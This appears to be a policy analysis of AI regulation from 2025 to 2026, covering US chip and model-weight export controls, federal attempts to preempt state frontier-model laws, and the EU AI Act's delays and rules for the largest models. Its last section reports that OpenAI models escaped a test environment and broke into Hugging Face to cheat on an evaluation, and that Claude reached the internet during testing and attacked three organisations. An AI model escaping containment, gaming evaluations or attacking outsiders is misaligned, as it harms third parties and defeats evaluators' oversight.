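BIS had difficulty writing a replacement. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a more streamlined one, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the draft would have restricted exports of AI chips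 to anywhere in the world without American approval.

Days earlier, the Commerce Department had promised that any new rules would not resemble Biden's framework, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous." People familiar with the draft told Reuters that it also seemed quite burdensome, and a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreements inside the administration (Freifeld, 2026).

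BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal took effect that day, although BIS is accepting comments until January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS kept two parts of the chip controls: an exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of American law over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

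BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. They need one too for any foreign data centre that they know will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Biden's Commerce Department had proposed a reporting rule for cloud companies that concerned a similar problem.

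The data centre control has a number of its own, but it measures the speed of the hardware and not the total computation in a model. It starts at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For 16-bit arithmetic:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second = 7.5 × 10^17

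About 760 H100s reach that speed, and they would need more than four years of running at full capacity to perform 10^26 operations. The new control therefore applies far below the scale of a frontier training run, and a Chinese customer can trigger it by either training or running models.

### The case for keeping the weight control

The complaints about second-tier status and lost sales concerned the chip quotas, and they had some merit. A government that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to look for other suppliers, and the quotas covered many friendly countries. But the administration has since struggled to do without broad chip licensing itself. Its withdrawn draft covered the whole world, and its new rule singles out five countries, several of them American partners.

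None of this was an argument against 4E091, the control on model weights. BIS could have deleted the quotas and kept that control, which its plan to rescind only portions of the rule allowed. The control would also have restricted American developers little, since they could release models at home, sell access abroad and send weights to allied companies. It would mainly have hurt customers elsewhere, such as a bank in India that wanted to run the best American model on its own machines, and the developers who hoped to sell it to them.

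The best reason to keep the control is that weights are easy to copy. Chip controls are meant to stop China from training the most powerful models, and a Chinese company that obtains the weights of one no longer needs to train it. The reasons BIS gave for its November 2026 rule, including cyber-espionage and better weapons, apply just as well to weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn had predicted in January 2025, in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), that the policy concerns behind Biden's rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials.

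It is less certain how much protection the control would have added. Developers already guard their weights because they are so valuable, and thieves would have ignored a licence requirement. The benefit would have come mostly from the security standards for weights stored abroad and from preventing careless or greedy sales. The 10^26 threshold was also a poor guide to which models were worth protecting. DeepSeek's V3, the base of R1, used about a thirtieth of that much training compute, so a closed American model of similar efficiency could have been well worth stealing and still fallen outside 4E091.

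On balance, the case for dropping the quotas was stronger than the case for dropping the control on model weights. The weight control was meant to keep American technology from China, so the claim that frontier rules help China applies poorly to it. Washington kept some power over models after the repeal, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two that Anthropic had already released.

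## The case for one light national standard, and the attempt to override state laws

After the federal reporting and export triggers were gone, developers still faced compute triggers in state law. California's governor signed the first such law, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York followed in December with the similar RAISE Act.

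President Trump, many Republicans in Congress and much of the technology industry wanted a single national standard to override state AI laws, an approach lawyers call preemption. Supporters tried to attach preemption to two large bills in 2025. When both attempts failed, Trump issued an executive order and then went back to Congress with a proposal. None of these efforts overrode SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

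### Fifty rulebooks for one product

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In it, the White House argued that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which is hardest on start-ups, and that American companies need freedom from cumbersome rules to win a race with foreign adversaries. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that sells across the country has to determine which laws apply to it and keep up as they change, work that doesn't improve its product.

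Supporters also object that one state can end up setting policy for the whole country. A developer trains a model once and sells much the same version everywhere, so if New York imposes a requirement on that model, the developer will usually meet it nationwide. New York's legislators then set policy for Texans, who cannot vote them out. Representatives Evans and Langworthy asked the administration to target the RAISE Act for this reason, calling New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026).

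The third argument is constitutional. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and a frontier model may have engineers in one state, chips in another and users in all fifty. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that also affects foreign policy and national security. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*, which also supports a national law, argued that such a law could supply common definitions and leave some state laws in place.

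The patchwork of state AI laws is much smaller for a frontier developer than it looks from the total number of laws. That total is uncertain because people disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, S&P Global gave 145, while The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) cited a count of just over 70, in 27 states. Many of these laws deal with matters such as chatbots that talk to children or software that screens job applicants. Only California, New York and, since July 2026, Illinois are known to have set duties for developers of the largest models, and those duties do not apply to start-ups that cannot afford an enormous training run.

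The complaint about a de facto national regulator applies better to SB 53, since one state is enough to cause the problem. But it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about fifty rulebooks. If one state's law works as a national standard, developers have a single rulebook and are objecting to who wrote it. Both complaints can hold only once large states start to demand different things, which may be happening. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that Illinois legislators copied parts of the California and New York laws but added an independent audit. The governor signed the bill that July, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

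### Replies from the states

Opponents mainly objected that Congress would abolish the states' rules without writing any of its own. Bullock (2025), of the legal research group LawAI, wrote in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that "federal framework" had become a euphemism for preemption, because voters like the idea of a national AI law much more than that of stopping states from passing their own.

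The White House's own proposals support that reading. In a March 2026 document, the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and not to create any new federal body to write AI rules. It also proposed that national security agencies learn what frontier models can do, partly by consulting the developers, but it did not propose requiring developers to answer.

State attorneys general defended their own authority, but some also wanted federal rules. In September 2026, 26 of them, from both parties, asked Congress to set up a comprehensive regulatory framework for AI development immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Five days later, US Attorney General Todd Blanche gave the administration's view of new AI laws: "We don't need it." He thought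 existing law was enough, according to Charles's *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws* (2026).

Governors were divided. Connecticut's Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 although CCIA had asked for a veto. Jared Polis of Colorado, a Democrat, regretted signing a law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning biased software decisions about things like loans and jobs. Bullock reports that Polis supported broad federal preemption to get rid of that law. Other governors had used their vetoes, as California's did on SB 1047, so states already had some protection against their own most burdensome bills.

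Groups outside government objected to the federal efforts on legal and safety grounds. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy organisation, contested each federal attempt to override state laws after December 2025, arguing that no president or agency can erase a state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that when two House members later drafted a national framework that would have overridden some state laws, a safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

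These replies are strong arguments against overriding state laws without a federal replacement. They give much less reason to oppose a federal law that required at least as much of frontier developers as SB 53 does, and the 26 attorneys general seem to have wanted a law like that.

### The moratorium in the budget bill

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations into the budget bill. The ban would have covered both existing and future state laws regulating AI models and systems. California could still have passed SB 53 that September, but it could not have enforced the law until 2035.

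Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, but a budget bill needs only a simple majority. Its provisions must concern federal spending or revenue, which a ban on state laws alone does not. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies therefore made the ban a condition of receiving money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet access.

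In the final drafts, as Bullock explains, the bill offered states another $500 million of broadband money. A state that took a share would have put its BEAD funding at risk if it regulated AI, but a state that declined could have regulated as it liked. Split evenly among the 56 states and territories in the programme, the new money came to about $9 million each:

$500 million ÷ 56 ≈ $8.9 million

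California could have given up the broadband money without much difficulty. Bullock quotes two critics, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who said during the debate that small conservative states with large rural populations needed the money, but that California and New York "can afford to take a pass". So the change that made the moratorium fit the Senate's rules also made it weakest against the two states most likely to regulate frontier models.

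The moratorium failed largely because of state laws that had nothing to do with frontier models. According to The Markup, senators worried about its effect on a Tennessee law that protects country musicians and on state laws against child sexual abuse material. The sponsors tried to add an exception for children's online safety, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

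The 99 senators in that vote included Cruz, who voted to drop his own provision once it had no chance of passing, so the vote does not prove, as people often claim, that almost nobody in Congress wanted preemption. It does show that a sweeping ban provokes opposition in both parties because it puts popular laws at risk along with the contested ones.

### The defence bill

Republicans tried again to preempt state laws in late 2025, using the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. Members are reluctant to vote it down over an unrelated clause. As an ordinary federal statute, the preemption clause would have overridden state laws directly, without having to buy the states' consent.

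In early December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that the final bill would not include the override of state laws. The override's sponsors never brought an agreed text to a vote, so no one can say whether they would have spared SB 53.

### What an executive order can and cannot do

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 about a week later. Either bill would have overridden state laws, but the order could not. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and an agency's regulations can too if Congress has given the agency that power. An executive order only tells federal officials what to do. Bullock points out that Trump did not claim to preempt any state law with this one. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order, on 1 January 2026.

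Trump could still order officials to put pressure on states with laws he disliked. A draft of the order that leaked in November named SB 53 as one of those laws and dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk. The signed version mentioned neither and criticised only Colorado's anti-discrimination law by name. Bullock thought the change made it "merely probable", rather than virtually certain, that officials would target SB 53.

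The order contained six tools. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom tracked most of them in a Washington Legal Foundation commentary (WLF, 2026). As of 22 June 2026, only one had met its deadline.

| Tool | Deadline | Could it reach SB 53? | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Yes, if a court accepted its argument | Created 9 January |
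| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March | Yes, most likely as a disclosure law | Unpublished |
| Notice withholding some broadband money from listed states | 11 March | Only through the list | Unpublished |
| Conditions on other federal grants | None | Yes | No sign of money withheld |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Yes, directly | Waiting for the list |
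| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March | No, because SB 53 does not govern a model's answers | Unpublished |

The Commerce Department's list mattered most, because the broadband notice and the FCC proceeding both depended on it. Trump told the department to include, at a minimum, laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 53 is a disclosure law, so the second category could have been written with it in mind. The order also told officials not to propose preempting state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure". That exception covers buildings and equipment, so it would not have protected a law that regulates models, even one triggered by compute.

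### Would the courts have agreed?

The task force's most obvious argument against SB 53 was that the law burdens interstate commerce. Courts have long read the Constitution as limiting such burdens even where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant commerce clause. In September 2025, a16z made this argument against state AI bills.

The argument relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Under *Pike*, courts can strike down even a state law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm argued that laws like the RAISE Act would bring little real safety, so there would be almost no benefit to weigh against the burden.

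Bullock thinks this would probably lose. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that such laws are generally valid unless a state is deliberately favouring its own businesses over outsiders. The justices also wrote that weighing costs against benefits is usually a job for voters and legislators. California would be especially hard to accuse of protectionism, because the duties it imposes fall on leading companies headquartered there, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

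Free speech might have been a better ground for challenging state laws. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose details of their training data. The district court refused to suspend the law during the case, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. AB 2013 has no compute trigger, but an appeals court ruling on how much a state can make an AI developer disclose would matter a good deal for SB 53.

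Losing federal money was a more practical threat. Trump wanted to deny listed states BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the part not needed to build networks, which Bullock puts at more than $21 billion nationally. The Markup reported that California had up to $1.8 billion of BEAD money at stake, but that probably overstates the danger, since the state had already committed much of it to specific construction projects.

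States could have sued, arguing that Congress provided the BEAD money for broadband and never let officials attach conditions about AI. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island accepted a similar argument against the Department of Transportation, which had tied its grants to immigration enforcement. A challenge to BEAD conditions would be harder to win, because under the programme's statute courts must uphold its decisions unless they find corruption, fraud or misconduct. Even a state that won might wait years for its money.

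The order went further with other federal grants, telling agencies to consider requiring a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law for as long as the grant lasted. That would have worked like a moratorium on one state at a time, without a vote in Congress. By Bullock's figures, discretionary grants to state and local governments exceed $250 billion a year, though the law authorizing each grant limits what officials can demand in return.

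Only the FCC's part of the order might have produced a national disclosure rule to replace the state ones. But Congress gave the FCC power over telecommunications, and an AI model is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility" after studying the question.

### What the two departments did

As of 22 June 2026, the Commerce Department had not published its list, which was due more than three months earlier, or issued the broadband notice. The delay probably helped SB 53, because no state could lose broadband money for being on the list until it was published.

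The Justice Department was more active, though against other kinds of law. On 9 April xAI sued to block Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which Trump had criticised in the order, and the department moved to join the case on 24 April. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. Legislators then repealed the law and passed a narrower one.

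This was a success for the administration, but the argument behind it does not apply to compute triggers. The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado had violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences between groups such as races or sexes while exempting software meant to increase diversity. California's SB 53 does not classify anyone by race or sex. The case also did not test the commerce argument, because the complaint, as Jenner & Block noted, did not raise the Colorado law's effect on other states. Colorado's officials had already partly abandoned their law before the department got involved, whereas California's have shown no such doubts about SB 53.

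The administration continued to oppose state AI laws. In July it proposed action against those it considered ideological, using Colorado's law as its example even though the state had already repealed it (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In August the Justice Department supported xAI in another lawsuit, this time against Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026).

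In November the Justice Department created a second AI task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law in court.

Politics may explain some of this restraint. Jung observed that lawsuits are slow and deal with one law at a time, and that the department had relied on xAI to bring the Colorado case. No frontier developer is known to have brought a similar case against SB 53, which mostly requires documents that, by Bullock's account, every frontier developer already publishes. The threats also did little to discourage state legislators. ABC News reported that they introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that some of the bills came from Republicans.

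### The March 2026 framework and the return to Congress

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative recommendations Trump had ordered in December. States would keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. They could not punish a developer for a crime someone else committed with its model, and they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development".

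Those last words would cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which apply to a company because of how it trained a model. If enacted as a statute, the framework would have been the surest way to remove those laws, but it was only a request to Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) notes that the framework contained no legislative language and gave no sign that any would follow.

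Members of Congress wrote their own versions. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state rules "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years, but left states free to regulate how people sell and use AI. The draft was more modest than the 2025 moratorium, and it avoided the state laws protecting musicians and children that the moratorium had threatened, a threat that had helped to defeat it. Yet it would have removed the few state laws on frontier developers while keeping most of the patchwork of state laws that start-ups complain about.

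Opposition came quickly. A House commission on AI, co-chaired by the Democrat Valerie Foushee, said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks. Anthropic wanted any preemption read narrowly, with doubtful cases going to the states. By late September, Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI legislation before the midterm elections except a weak measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

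Democrats then won the House, which made a broad override even less likely. On 19 November Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act, a later bill from her and Obernolte, would let stricter state laws remain in force.

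## The European case for simplifying and delaying, and why the rules for the largest models survived

American developers wanted a single national AI law. The European Union already had a single law, the AI Act, so its European critics campaigned to delay and simplify it. They got much of what they wanted in July 2026, when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. But the EU kept the duties that begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

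### Growth, standards and legal uncertainty

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, made the economic case in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, which he wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Comparing Europe mainly with the United States, he argued that American productivity had pulled ahead since the 1990s largely because American companies had built the digital industries and European ones had not. He blamed a divided market, expensive energy and low investment as well as regulation. He criticised the AI Act, among other laws, for restricting companies before any harm had occurred, and singled out its compute threshold, which some leading models had already passed.

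Draghi worried about China too, mostly as an industrial competitor and a supplier of raw materials. But his complaint about AI rules did not depend on a race with China, and he published it four months before DeepSeek released R1.

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) says that by November 2025 the Act had become "a focal point" in the debate about Europe's poor record of turning inventions into businesses. The paper was written for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft. It shares some of the worries of the Act's critics, but points out that much of the Act states principles and lets companies work out with the authorities how to meet them. That can make compliance cheaper if official guidance arrives in time.

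The technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The EU relies on European standards bodies to turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications, and a company that follows a recognised standard can presume that it complies. Without one, a company that makes hospital software has to guess how much human oversight is enough, and a regulator may later disagree. EU lawmakers eventually accepted this complaint, writing in the preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that late standards and late preparations by national governments had made the burden "heavier than expected".

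On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission in an open letter to "stop the clock" for two years. They wanted the pause to cover the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the duties for general-purpose models, due four weeks after the letter. Most signatories used AI or built it into products. Mistral, a French developer of large models, was the main exception.

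The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said there would be no pause and no grace period, because the law set the deadlines. The Commission could not have moved them alone, since only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend the Act, and four weeks was too short for that.

In practice, developers got a lenient first year. According to Commission guidance reproduced by EUbusiness, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, would spend that year helping developers comply, because its enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

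In a September 2025 speech, Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and proposed pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were clearer. Although he was Europe's best-known critic of the compute threshold, he did not ask the EU to pause the model rules, including the duties attached to the threshold. He said that the first stages of the law had caused no major complications and that new guidance had clarified what developers were responsible for.

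### The duties above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act's strictest model rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities.

A developer can include arguments in its two-week notification to the Commission that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The developer must support them with evidence, such as benchmark results, and the duties apply while the Commission decides.

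The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The definition sets a higher bar as the best models improve, even though the compute threshold stays fixed. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was among the most advanced in the world in 2023. By 2026 its developer could point to many stronger models and would therefore have a much better case for an exemption. This makes the presumption less rigid than it looks, although a small developer would still have to pay for the tests and lawyers.

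The law describes the duties in a few lines, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives the details. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with comments from more than 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

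| Duty in the AI Act | What a developer promises by signing the Code |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses | Test for the main risks before release, in most cases with independent outside evaluators |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model stays within that limit |
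| Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| Protect the model and its hardware | Guard the parameters against theft by outsiders and employees |

Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer direct or shut down a model. Each developer defines acceptable risk for itself, so the Code is stricter about the process than the result.

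The Code left some legal uncertainty. One commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is effective. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows that the Commission was still working out how to interpret this commitment in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code appeared. It includes a detailed checklist for developers. The AI Office also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need, which the Commission described in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

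### Who signed, and who counts as a developer

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

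xAI accepted the safety chapter for the largest models but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which have little to do with frontier risk. If the safety duties had been the main grievance, we would expect the reverse. Among the large American developers Soares lists, only Meta declined to commit to the safety chapter.

European companies that adapt other people's models had a different worry. The law puts its model duties on the "provider", and a bank or carmaker that fine-tuned an American model might have become one by accident. The Commission dealt with this in its July 2025 guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that comes to:

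3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Hardly anyone fine-tunes a model with a third of the compute used to train it, since fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent, according to Heim and Koessler. A company that doesn't know how much compute the original developer used can compare its own use with a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. The Commission thus freed nearly all of Europe's AI users from the systemic-risk duties without changing the law.

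The duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission returned to the deadlines on 19 November 2025, when it proposed a package of changes to digital law called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for high-risk systems would start some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, rather than on a fixed date, and by a final deadline at the latest.

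Making the start date depend on a Commission decision would have replaced one uncertainty with another. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) pointed out that nobody knew when the Commission would decide, or whether the Omnibus would pass, and told the law firm's clients to keep preparing for the old deadline. Lawmakers dropped the condition and made the final deadlines the new starting dates (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

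| Subject | AI Act before | Proposal of November 2025 | Law adopted in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after standards are ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after standards are ready, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
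| Teaching staff about AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Governments encourage companies to do so | Companies must support staff in learning |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
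| Duties for general-purpose models, including those above 10^25 FLOP | 2 August 2025 | No change | No change |
| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | No change | No change |

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies that had counted on the delay saved some money compared with those that had already paid to meet the original deadline.

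Both supporters and critics of the high-risk rules objected to the delay. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a consumer and financial reform group, told Euronews (2025) that a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person ever knowing. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the EU demanded too much of high-risk systems and had only gained time with changes that were "more cosmetic than real".

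Raposo is right that most of the requirements remain, so companies can make the same argument in 2027 if the standards are late again. But calling the changes "cosmetic" goes too far, because lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could have made ordinary convenience features high-risk, and let the Commission remove requirements that duplicate existing product law.

The simplification package strengthened the AI Office's oversight of the largest developers. The Commission had proposed making the AI Office, instead of 27 sets of national authorities, the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists a bigger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes lawmakers adopted.

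### Why the model duties survived

The model duties may have survived because of timing. They had applied for more than three months when the Commission made its proposal, in which it noted that they were "already applicable". Suspending them then would mostly have penalised companies that had already paid to comply, whereas postponing a rule before it starts saves companies money.

Timing alone would probably not have protected the duties on model developers. The requirement to train staff had applied since February 2025, and the EU weakened it anyway. The Commission could also have proposed delaying its own power to fine them, which was still more than eight months from taking effect.

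The number and nationality of the affected companies probably mattered more. High-risk rules affect banks, employers, hospitals and manufacturers in every member state, so every government had voters and companies that wanted relief. Only a few companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, and most of them are American. Governments did lobby for European developers that stood to gain. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*.

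American ownership also brought pressure in the other direction. Vance had warned Europe in Paris against tighter rules for American technology companies. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in 2026, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. But the Commission gave relief to the sectors where European companies had most at stake. If it had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would have started by relaxing the rules for frontier models.

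The Code is the explanation for the rules' survival that best fits the EU's official reasons for the delay. Lawmakers justified the delay by citing missing standards and unprepared national authorities. Neither reason applied to developers of the largest models, who had a detailed Code and a single regulator in Brussels. The Code was published in July 2025, after the Act's May deadline, which lent some support to the companies' letter that summer. But by November most of the large developers had signed the Code, and a pause would have rewarded Meta, which had not.

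These causes all favored keeping the model rules, so it is hard to say which was decisive. If the Code mattered most, further delay to the high-risk rules should become less likely once their standards are ready. The model rules could lose support as more European companies cross the threshold if they survived mainly because Europe had few developers.

### Attempts to change the number

The threshold is easier to change than the deadlines. The Commission can amend it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object. In July 2025 it planned to brief governments on an update that September. Bertuzzi reported that supporters of revising the threshold included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped chair the drafting of the Code. The Commission preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider simplification of digital law.

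Meyers and colleagues wanted the AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds altogether, partly because developers can now train capable small models on the outputs of larger ones. They also saw a drawback in relying so heavily on one number, because developers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor their models after release or report serious incidents. Raising the threshold would therefore free some developers from these cheap duties as well as the expensive ones.

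By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, although it expected to face many more models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

Keeping the 10^25 threshold burdens the regulator as well as developers. If tens of models need supervision, a small office has to give each one little attention or ignore most of them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The threshold would then serve as a first filter, and officials would decide which developers to scrutinise closely.

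### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

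The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, according to Borak's *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026). Stan reported that it can fine a provider just for refusing to answer a request for information. Procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July let it evaluate models through an API, the connection software developers use to send requests to a model, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

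The AI Office had few people to use these powers. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. The Commission has asked for another 38 employees in the 2027 budget.

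The AI Office nevertheless started quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, thought the requests showed officials now expected companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help it learn about problems that developers do not report.

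Its first serious test came from incidents that happened before its powers took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan reported that the models did it to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

*KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. According to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which cites Euronews, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Both companies faced this scrutiny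 even though they had signed the Code.

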